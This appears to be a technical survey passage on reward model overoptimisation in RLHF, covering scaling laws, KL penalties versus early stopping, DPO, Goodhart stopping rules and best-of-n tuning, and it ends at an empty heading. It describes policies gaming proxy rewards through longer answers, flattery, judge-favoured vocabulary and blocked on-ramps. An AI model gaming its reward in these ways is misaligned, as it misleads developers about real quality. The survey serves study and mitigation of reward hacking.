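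More comparisons also raised gold reward, though a and b changed less regularly with the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance, and optimising against them achieved little. A reward model that always guesses has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on held-out comparisons to 0.686, and four passes through the same data brought it only to 0.684. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as those four passes, brought it to 0.655. Larger reward models needed nearly as many comparisons as small ones to beat chance, but this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the team warned that it might be a quirk of their setup.

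Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimisation. The 6-billion-weight policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-weight one and gained less from optimisation, as expected of a model with less room to improve. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This held for a proxy of 12 million weights and for one of 3 billion. The larger policy also drifted more slowly per training step. If larger policies were better at exploiting a reward model's errors, their gold reward should have peaked at a lower KL divergence, so these runs give no reason to train a smaller policy as a protection against overoptimisation. However, they compared only two policy sizes, which differ by a factor of five.

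As with the Reddit summaries, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, and its gold reward peaked at a higher divergence. The two methods look more alike when plotted against proxy reward. On that scale, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but peaked at a higher gold reward.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the law also predicts that splitting a run of length d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b · d · log k to the final gold reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that overoptimisation shrank over successive rounds but had not vanished after four.

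### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

In one set of PPO runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion weights each. A penalised run moves away from the reference policy more slowly, and under a strong penalty it settles at some distance from it. When the team plotted gold reward against KL divergence, the curves for the different penalties coincided. A run held at a given distance by a penalty had no higher gold reward than an unpenalised run stopped at that distance.

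At the same KL divergence, penalised runs had a higher proxy reward, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. A developer without a gold model would have concluded that the penalty produced a better policy for the same drift. For this reason, the team left the penalty out of all their other experiments. They could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update, which also slows the drift, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

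Readers asked about the result on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, under a post by the paper's first author, who writes there as leogao. One reader had expected a penalty and early stopping to have different effects, and pointed out that in a sense they did. The two procedures reach the same gold reward with different proxy rewards, so they must produce different policies that the gold model happens to score alike. The reader argued that the gold rewards should stop matching for a large proxy trained on plenty of data. Such a proxy would nearly agree with the gold model, so a penalty that improved the proxy reward at a given distance should improve the gold reward too.

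A strongly penalised run takes many more steps to reach the same distance, and the authors guessed in reply that those extra steps might "do something weird". The additional proxy reward might then come entirely from additional exploitation, and with a good enough reward model it would disappear instead of turning into real quality. The reader therefore expected the penalty to beat early stopping when the reward model is good, while the authors' guess implies that it would still have no advantage. The 2022 runs can't show which prediction is right, because they used only one size of proxy.

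Another reader asked whether anybody had quantified the match. The authors answered that they had observed the gold curves overlapping, which means that early stopping alone can reach any combination of gold reward and divergence that a penalty can. They had not measured how far the penalised policies were from the stopped ones. They were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper because it was sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. They had seen the same behaviour in other environments, but also some evidence that other settings did not produce it.

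That caution was justified, since Flow-GRPO, a method for training image generators, gave the opposite result in 2025. For language models, Coste, Anwar and colleagues found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that a penalty alone could remove the fall in gold reward if its coefficient was as high as 0.2, but that this significantly reduced final performance. This is compatible with the early-stopping view, because a policy held well short of the peak avoids the decline but also misses some of the gains before it.

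### What the synthetic setup leaves out

The experiment measures how far a small reward model drifts from the large gold model, not from human judgment, and the gold model makes errors of its own. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole that lets water into its cavity. The gold model scored it at 0.55, above the sponge, though most people would rank the sponge higher.

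In the LessWrong discussion, the authors distinguished three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The reward model is less reliable on new kinds of output, it captures its training comparisons imperfectly, and the comparisons themselves may not reflect what people intend. The synthetic setup includes the first two gaps but not the third, which leogao thought was plausibly most of the difficulty. The third gap mattered for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, since a gold model trained on users' ratings would probably have given the flattery high scores.

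The setup may also make proxies look better than they are. The proxies and the gold model all belonged to the GPT-3 family, and related models may share errors. If the gold model makes the same mistake as the proxy, a policy can exploit that mistake without lowering its gold reward.

The main runs all used the same set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings, although the team saw visually similar curves in the WebGPT environment. None of the runs involved adversarial exploitation, so a peak estimated from these laws may be later than the true peak for a policy capable of it.

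### The same curve without a separate reward model

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with open models, using a gold model of 7 billion weights, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a policy of 1.4 billion. They reproduced the rise and fall qualitatively, both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. They also found again that larger reward models and more data raised the final gold reward.

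A harder test is whether the laws apply to methods that have no separate reward model to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The extra term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts this expression into the usual reward-model loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the policy also serves as its own reward model.

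Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. They replaced gold reward with a win rate, the share of a policy's summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the ones in the dataset.

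As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell under all three methods. When β was small, letting the policy drift freely, the best checkpoint often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Even a single full pass, which many developers would regard as cautious, could therefore be too long.

The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The experiment therefore supports using the square root of KL divergence but does not distinguish between the two laws. *RePO* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning law also fits GPT-4 win rates accurately when d is replaced by a quite different quantity, the average margin between the policy's implicit rewards for chosen and rejected answers. A flexible curve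 with one hump can probably describe many such runs, and a good fit to existing data is much weaker evidence than the advance prediction for best-of-n.

Rafailov and colleagues show that a policy can overoptimise even without a separate reward model, because the comparisons leave too much undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the first two answers have equal probability. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them meets this condition, but so does one that puts almost all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny part of the possible answers, so training can move probability onto outputs that appear in no comparison.

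The usual training statistics did not reveal the peak. For models of a given size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on comparisons was clearly related to the win rate. Developers using DPO, like those using PPO, therefore need an outside judge to choose a checkpoint.

Smaller policies did overoptimise more here. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-weight policy drifted much farther than the larger ones and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-weight policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This need not contradict the 2022 result, because in DPO the policy is also the reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that smaller reward models overoptimise more.

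Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well the length of an answer predicted its implicit reward. The link was strongest in the smallest model, and stronger in models that had to stay close to the reference policy. They suggest that limiting a policy's capacity, or how far it can move from the reference policy, makes it rely more on simple features such as length. If so, a capacity limit may prevent subtle exploits but not crude ones.

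### Newer models and more data, 2025 and 2026

Larger reward models have also helped at much greater scale. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same policy, with 7 billion weights, against reward models ranging from 7 billion to 72 billion weights. The largest gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained against the smallest reward model, but its answer length was much more stable with the largest.

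The effect of data was the part that the 2022 laws described least well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for it, starting from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove two limits on the average gain over the reference policy:

gain ≤ σ · √(2K)

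gain ≤ σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM))

Here K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from showing that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, then choosing the t that makes this bound smallest. This limit explains why gold reward starts out growing with the square root of KL divergence. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and a policy can do no better on average than pick the best of those.

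Together, the limits suggest that further drift brings no gain once K passes roughly log(pM). Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that threshold by only log 10, or 2.3 nats. The ceiling on quality rises even more slowly. Doubling it requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

The theory does not explain the fall. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and the performance of a policy optimised against it levels off without getting worse. The decline in real experiments must therefore come from reward models that make poorer use of their data, or from rewards that do not fit the simplified model.

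To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the peak gold reward under best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Apart from a constant, the peak grew in proportion to √(log M). With clean labels, this relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57% for the smallest proxy. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiment firmly rules out rapid growth but only weakly favours √(log M) over log M. It involved no policy training or human preferences, so the suggested KL budget is untested for PPO.

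Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories and picked the better one. The gold judge had 32 billion weights and was trained on votes on Reddit stories. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, a smaller judge chose between them, and the researchers updated the policy with DPO. They then used the gold judge's verdicts to give snapshots of the policies Elo ratings, as in chess.

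Making the judge larger helped even beyond the size of the policy. For a policy with 4 billion weights and judges that gave only a verdict, the run's five best snapshots had an average rating of 1,467 with a 4-billion-weight judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-weight judge.

A judge's accuracy poorly predicted how useful it was for training. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and data. Raychev and colleagues compared judges saved at different points in their training. One that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of held-out pairs trained a better policy than a later one that agreed on 82.3%. Judges that reasoned in writing before their verdict were more accurate at every size than those that did not, but they led to a lower peak in seven of eight matched settings.

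These rankings depend on the gold judge. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best snapshot began with the same line, which a human reader would soon have noticed. A different, much larger model compared stories from the two kinds of training and showed no clear preference, choosing those from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases.

The study gives no law in terms of KL divergence because only smoothed divergence records survived. Within the range it tested, the weakest DPO regularisation gave the highest gold rating: 1,122 at β = 0.002, compared with 357 at β = 0.1 in the recorded data. Those runs had presumably not yet reached their peak, so a tighter limit on drift would only have lowered their quality.

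Policy size affected when the peak came, an effect Gao and colleagues had not seen. With a 4-billion-weight reasoning judge, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights peaked near the end of the run, which lasted about 460 steps. The 4-billion-weight policy peaked near step 320. The 8-billion-weight policy peaked near step 130, but reached the highest rating. The larger policies may have moved further from their starting point with each step, in which case the peaks could still lie at similar KL divergences. Even then, a developer who chose a stopping step that suited the 4-billion-weight policy would train the 8-billion-weight one for about 190 steps past its peak.

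## A stopping rule with a proof, 2023

Gao and colleagues located the peak in quality by measuring gold reward throughout training, which a developer without a gold model cannot do. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that does not require measuring true reward during training. The rule uses the proxy reward, a record of how the policy's behaviour changes, and an upper limit on how far the proxy and true reward can differ. If that limit is correct, true reward provably never falls before the rule stops training. The proof uses a geometric picture of what policies can do.

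### Policies as points in a polytope

The setting is a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts over time. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. The reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. In a maze, the states are squares and the actions are moves. For a chatbot that answers a single question, the state can be the prompt and the action can be the whole answer, so the process ends after one step.

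A policy's total reward depends on its action probabilities in a complicated way, because each action also affects which states the agent reaches later. The relation becomes simple if one describes the policy by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later visits:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

where the sum runs over all steps t. The expected total reward is then

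J = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a)

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. This is a plain weighted sum, so reward is linear in occupancy. If one policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, its reward does too.

A list of numbers is a possible occupancy measure only if none of them is negative and the visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, such as a triangle or a cube. Its corners correspond to policies that never randomise. With ten states and four actions, the polytope has 10 × (4 − 1) = 30 dimensions. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and the best policy for it corresponds to the point farthest in that direction.

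### How training turns against the true reward

Since rewards are directions, the angle between a proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. Before measuring it, Karwowski and colleagues remove from each reward any part that all policies earn equally, since that part cannot favour one policy over another. In the single-question case, this means subtracting the average score of all possible answers. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically. At any angle below 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

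Training moves in a straight line until it reaches a side of the polytope, where the probability of some action has dropped to zero. The fastest way to keep raising the proxy is then to move along that side, and this new direction may reduce the true reward.

In an invented example, a chatbot can give three answers to one question. A and B are acceptable, and C is terrible. The reward model scores A slightly higher than B. People may prefer B, or they may prefer A by a wider margin than the scores show.

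| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| True reward if people prefer B | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| True reward if people prefer A | 4 | 1 | −5 |

The polytope is a triangle with one answer at each corner. Training starts at the centre, where each answer has a probability of one third and every reward averages zero. Along the steepest path, probability moves from C to A and B until C has none left, A has 53% and B has 47%. From there, only a shift from B to A can raise the proxy.

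| Stage of training | Proxy reward | True reward if people prefer B | True reward if people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C reaches zero | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.60 |
| Always A | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Both possible true rewards are about 13 degrees from the proxy, and both rise until the bend. After the bend, true reward keeps rising if people prefer A and falls if they prefer B. A developer who sees only the proxy cannot tell whether true reward is rising or falling.

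In larger problems the path bends many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gained per unit of movement never increases along the steepest path. If a later stretch were steeper than the one before it, a straight shortcut across the polytope would also have been steeper, and the steepest path would have followed it. The path therefore turns further from the proxy's direction as optimisation continues, so a fall in true reward becomes more likely. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path, because such algorithms also climb the proxy by the steepest route available.

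### The rule

Training should stop before the first step, from policy i to policy i + 1, for which

(J₁(i + 1) − J₁(i)) / ‖η(i + 1) − η(i)‖ < sin(θ) · ‖R₁‖

Here J₁ is the expected proxy reward, ‖η(i + 1) − η(i)‖ is the straight-line distance between the two occupancy measures, and ‖R₁‖ is the length, or norm, of the proxy's vector. The angle θ is the developer's upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

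Per unit of movement, a step raises the proxy reward by ‖R₁‖ times the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy's direction. Suppose θ is 30 degrees. Its sine is 0.5, so training stops once a step gains less than half of what a step straight along the proxy would. This happens when the path has bent more than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction, because the cosine of 60 degrees is also 0.5. A true reward 30 degrees from the proxy, on the side away from the bend, is then more than 90 degrees from the path, so the next step would lower it. As long as the bend is below 60 degrees, no reward within 30 degrees of the proxy can fall.

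In the three-answer example, the path bends by 83 degrees when C reaches zero, so a developer who sets θ to 30 degrees stops there. If people prefer B, stopping saves 0.47, the difference between 2.47 and 2. If they prefer A, it gives up 1.4 of a possible gain of 4, or 35%.

The pseudocode has the inequality reversed in both the 2023 version and the later conference version of the same title (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024). Anyone who followed the pseudocode literally would stop on the opening straight stretch, where the proxy gain per unit is greatest. The inequality is correct in the theorem, its proof and the corollary that states the rule.

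### Every fall prevented, at a price

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, branching trees, and random networks of up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions and blended them in different proportions to get ten proxies at a range of angles from the true reward. They used no neural networks, and calculated the policies by value iteration, a standard method for small problems, at 27 levels of optimisation pressure.

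Of the 30,400 resulting data points, 19.3% showed true reward rising and then falling. Larger angles went with bigger falls and earlier peaks, while the number of states made no detectable difference. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers sampled the random rewards, so it doesn't measure how often overoptimisation occurs with reward models trained on human comparisons.

The rule prevented every fall. The cost, compared with training to the end, varied a great deal:

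| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median | Lost in the worst quarter of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 72% or more |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% | 70% or more |
| Grid with random rewards | 29% | 21% | 46% or more |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 36% or more |
| Random network | 10% | 0.1% | 15% or more |

These figures come from runs that controlled optimisation pressure by rewarding randomness in the policy. A second method gave nearly the same results.

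In about four runs out of five, true reward never fell, so stopping early could only lose reward. Even where true reward did fall, the rule often lost more reward than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs, which gives an expected loss from stopping of 0.388 − 1.863h, where h is the size of the fall as a share of the range between the worst and best possible true reward. The line crosses zero at h = 0.21, so on average a fall had to exceed about a fifth of that range before stopping early gained reward, and small falls were far more common than large ones. Individual runs scattered widely around the line. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a fall matters more than performance.

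### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds only if θ is at least as large as the true angle. If the true angle is larger, true reward can fall as far as it would have without any rule. In the three-answer example, a developer who set θ to 5 degrees would stop only at a bend of more than 85 degrees. The path bends by 83 degrees, so training would continue until the policy always gave answer A, and true reward would drop to 2 if people preferred B. Setting θ too high keeps the guarantee but stops training sooner than necessary.

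The researchers knew the angle in their experiments because they had created both rewards. When the angle is unknown, they suggest estimating it from the amount of training data and the learning method, or from a costly evaluation of true reward such as expert judgement. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to the angle. Suppose the earlier example has 100 equally likely answers, one of them an exploit that scores just above the best ordinary answer. The reward model is highly accurate on random pairs, yet its angle to the true reward is about 20 degrees.

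With θ set to 20 degrees, the rule works well in that example. True quality peaks at about 0.85 along the steepest path and ends at zero. The rule stops training when true quality is about 0.81 and roughly half of the answers have dropped out. But the angle gives every possible answer the same weight, however rarely the reference policy writes it. If the reference policy wrote the exploit once in a million answers, the reward model would look almost perfect on held-out comparisons, and the angle would still be 20 degrees.

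This is a serious problem for language models because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish that no annotator has judged, so comparisons give little information about the angle over all strings. A developer who wanted a safe limit might have to set θ close to 90 degrees, and the rule would then end training almost as soon as the path bent.

Measuring the movement is also hard. A developer can calculate occupancy measures in a small environment by solving a set of linear equations, but in a large one they have to estimate them from many runs of the policy, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. Karwowski and colleagues approximated the steepest path even in their small environments, because the exact calculation was infeasible.

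For a language model, the distance can be tiny even when the policy's answers change completely, because it depends on the squared change in each answer's probability. If a policy moves all its probability from one set of a billion equally likely answers to another such set, the distance is about 0.00004, compared with 1.4 for a policy that switches from one fixed answer to another.

The rule is robust to one kind of error, which occurs when a training algorithm doesn't follow the steepest path. The proxy reward gained per unit of movement may then dip and recover, and the rule may stop training at the dip. This loses possible gains, but true reward still doesn't fall.

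### Optimising for the worst case

Stopping selects a point on one training path. Karwowski and colleagues also propose searching all policies for the one whose true reward is highest in the worst case, taken over every reward of the same length within θ of the proxy. They show that this means maximising

J₁ − tan(θ) · ‖R₁‖ · ‖η⊥‖

where η⊥ is the part of the policy's occupancy measure at right angles to the proxy. Movement along the proxy raises every candidate reward, but sideways movement may lower the true one, so the objective charges for it. The charge grows with θ, from 0.09 per unit at 5 degrees to 0.58 at 30, for a proxy of length 1. The objective has no false peaks, because any local maximum is also the global one. In the three-answer example with θ at 30 degrees, the worst-case policy is the same one that the stopping rule selects. Karwowski and colleagues report no experiments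 with this objective, and it needs the same θ and the same occupancy measures as the rule.

They also describe how to resume training after the rule halts it. The developer gathers more information about the true reward, gets a better proxy with a smaller θ, and continues. If θ can shrink towards zero, this procedure provably ends at the best policy for the true reward. It resembles the Atari runs in which new comparisons kept arriving during training, except that the rule would determine when new information was needed.

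### Measuring disagreement where there is data

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaced the angle with the correlation r between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy plays the same role as the reference policy in RLHF. A correlation is also the cosine of an angle, so 0.87 corresponds to 30 degrees, but here each state and action is weighted by how often the base policy visits it. This means r can be high even if the proxy is completely wrong about behaviour that the base policy never shows.

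One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. In ordinary driving, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher, so speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely but the cars on the ramps never arrive.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement over the base policy:

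true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has gained one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so true reward may have fallen. There is no guarantee if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does.

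Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, therefore subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward during training. The usual KL penalty in RLHF compares the actions that two policies choose in each state, while the occupancy penalty also covers the states they reach. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each moment stayed close to the base policy in its actions but led to very different blood glucose levels. Chi-squared divergence also penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy more heavily than KL divergence does. When a policy makes such behaviour 1,000 times more common, each occurrence counts as about 7 in the average that defines KL divergence and 999 in the one that defines χ².

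Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In the chatbot environment, a gold reward model supplied the true reward. The scores below are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
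| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

The occupancy penalty helped most with blood glucose, where the KL penalty gave no improvement over the base policy. For the chatbot, the difference between 16.81 and 16.94 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. All these figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not have identified from the proxy alone.

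Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raised the lower limit by solving for the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. With p for the proxy gain, their limit is

true gain ≥ r · p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

In the example above, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8 when χ² is 1, but the limit is still −0.24 when χ² is 4. Training against this worst case gave better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, with comparable true reward.

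Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method undertrained the second network it uses to estimate drift, which learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. As a result, policies entered situations the base policy never reached and were not fully penalised for it. More training reduced the problem. The correlation r is still as hard to determine as θ. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it, and for each task they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose.

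A penalty can also fail at every strength. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tests this in four small grid environments. In each, the researchers compared a safe starting policy, a policy that hacked the reward and a policy trained on the true reward, to see whether any penalty strength would rank the one trained on the true reward highest. The penalty has to be weak enough to allow a large improvement and strong enough to rule out the hack. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength did both in any of ten runs, whichever divergence they used. In the tomato-watering grid, at best three runs in ten had a suitable strength. Laidlaw and colleagues' good tomato result is consistent with this, because they used a different base policy and looked for improvement over it, not for a penalty that would favour one particular policy.

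Penalties of this kind work best when the starting policy is already good. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use human comparisons to correct the proxy reward itself when no such policy is available (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*).

### Language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2023 stopping rule on a language model. The nearest experiments are the chatbot runs by Laidlaw and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, who used a proxy with 70 million weights and a "true" reward model with 8 billion. Both teams penalised drift throughout training rather than using an angle to decide when to stop.

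These runs also could not show whether occupancy measures help with language models. When a chatbot gives one answer to one prompt, its actions do not affect which prompts come next, so penalising occupancy is the same as penalising actions. The two differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because each action changes the situations it faces later. Laidlaw and colleagues expected occupancy penalties to matter for such models, but their own language-model experiment covered only single answers.

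## Stopping early when sampling: how many answers to draw

In best-of-n sampling, which involves no training, drawing fewer answers is the equivalent of stopping early. Choosing too large an n does no lasting damage, because the developer can use a smaller n for the next question.

Testing different values of n is also cheaper than testing checkpoints, because one pool of answers serves for all of them. Suppose a developer has N answers to a question, ranked by proxy score from worst to best, and knows the true quality of each. OpenAI describes an estimator that averages over every possible set of n answers from the pool. The answer with rank i wins a set when the other n − 1 members all rank below it, so its weight in the average is

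C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take four answers with true qualities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, in order of proxy score. The estimated quality is 0.53 for one draw, 0.60 for two, 0.53 for three and 0.40 for four, so two draws are best.

The estimator still needs true scores, so it would be convenient if the proxy score alone showed when to stop.

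### True reward can fall while the proxy is still rising

One tempting rule is to add draws until the proxy score levels off. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that this is unsafe, because true reward may begin to fall before the proxy stops improving. An invented case with five possible answers makes the point exactly:

| Answer | Share of the reference policy's output | True reward | Proxy reward |
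|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is nearly right about the three common answers and badly wrong about the two rare ones. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| Draws | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
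| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

True reward peaks at eight draws, when almost a third of the proxy's rise is still to come. True reward is below its starting value by the time the proxy seems to level off, gaining only 0.03 between 50 and 100 draws.

True reward can also peak at n = 1. Wahi's second proxy gives answer a, which is common but useless, the highest score, 0.90. A second draw then raises the average proxy reward from 0.75 to 0.85 but cuts the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. If a proxy instead equals true reward plus a constant, it ranks every answer correctly, and drawing more answers never does harm. We therefore can't tell from a rising proxy score which case applies.

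Wahi also reports a case from a production system in which the optimisation came from revising the prompt rather than from sampling. The new prompt used vocabulary that an automated judge favoured, which raised the share of explanations passing the judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### When true reward has a single peak

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study best-of-n and two variants of it, and use some true scores to look for the best n.

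*Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). At λ = 0 the reward model has no influence, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. When λ = 1 and three answers score 1, 2 and 3, it picks the highest-scoring answer 67% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 9% of the time.

For each question, *best-of-Poisson* draws one answer plus a random number of others, then keeps the one with the highest score. The number of extra answers follows a Poisson distribution with average μ. This allows finer control than best-of-n because μ, unlike n, doesn't have to be a whole number. If the developer first converts the scores to percentiles, best-of-Poisson also comes very close to the best possible policy under a KL penalty, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher for the same average proxy score. Changing μ therefore has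 nearly the same effect as retraining the policy with a different penalty, but requires no training.

Percentiles also make the theory simple. Let u be an answer's proxy percentile among the reference policy's answers, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the average true reward at that percentile. Best-of-n selects percentile u with density n · u^(n−1), so

expected true reward = ∫ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

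where the integral runs from 0 to 1. If r(u) falls towards the very top of the ranking, enough draws will eventually reduce true reward.

Bounded true reward isn't enough to guarantee that its expectation has at most one turning point as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it is, and state the same for μ. With at most one turning point, the expectation could only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. But suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of learned reward, and between the 99th and 99.99th, have a quality of 1, and all others have a quality of 0. Expected quality peaks at 0.63 with three draws, drops to 0.29 with 25, climbs to 0.95 at around 460, and falls from then on.

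The result does hold if r(u) changes direction only once, for example by rising up to some percentile and then falling. A reward model with one kind of exploit at the top of its ranking would meet this condition, but one with different exploits at different ranks might not. Soft best-of-n has no such guarantee, and Khalaf and colleagues found it numerically harder to tune.

### HedgeTune

Their procedure, HedgeTune, finds the setting at which true reward stops rising. For best-of-n it works as follows:

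1. Draw answers from the reference policy and score each one with both the reward model and a trusted measure of true reward. The trusted measure might be an AI judge or a large reward model that is too expensive for everyday use.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u.
3. For a trial value of n, estimate the slope of expected true reward from the scored answers.
4. Adjust n with a standard root-finding method, such as bisection, until the slope is zero, and round to a whole number.

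The equation to solve is

∫ r(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The bracket is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 10 the boundary is the 90.5th percentile, so a slight increase in n moves probability from answers below that percentile to answers above it. At the peak, this shift does not change average quality.

For best-of-Poisson, the equation sets the average of r(u) · (u − 1 + u/(μu + 1)) to zero. For soft best-of-n, the developer simulates many sets of n percentiles and looks for the λ at which the average covariance between true reward and percentile across the sets is zero. None of this requires access to the policy's weights or output probabilities. Because r(u) may turn more than once, a root of the equation could be a trough, so it also helps to plot the whole curve with OpenAI's estimator.

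### Where the peaks fell

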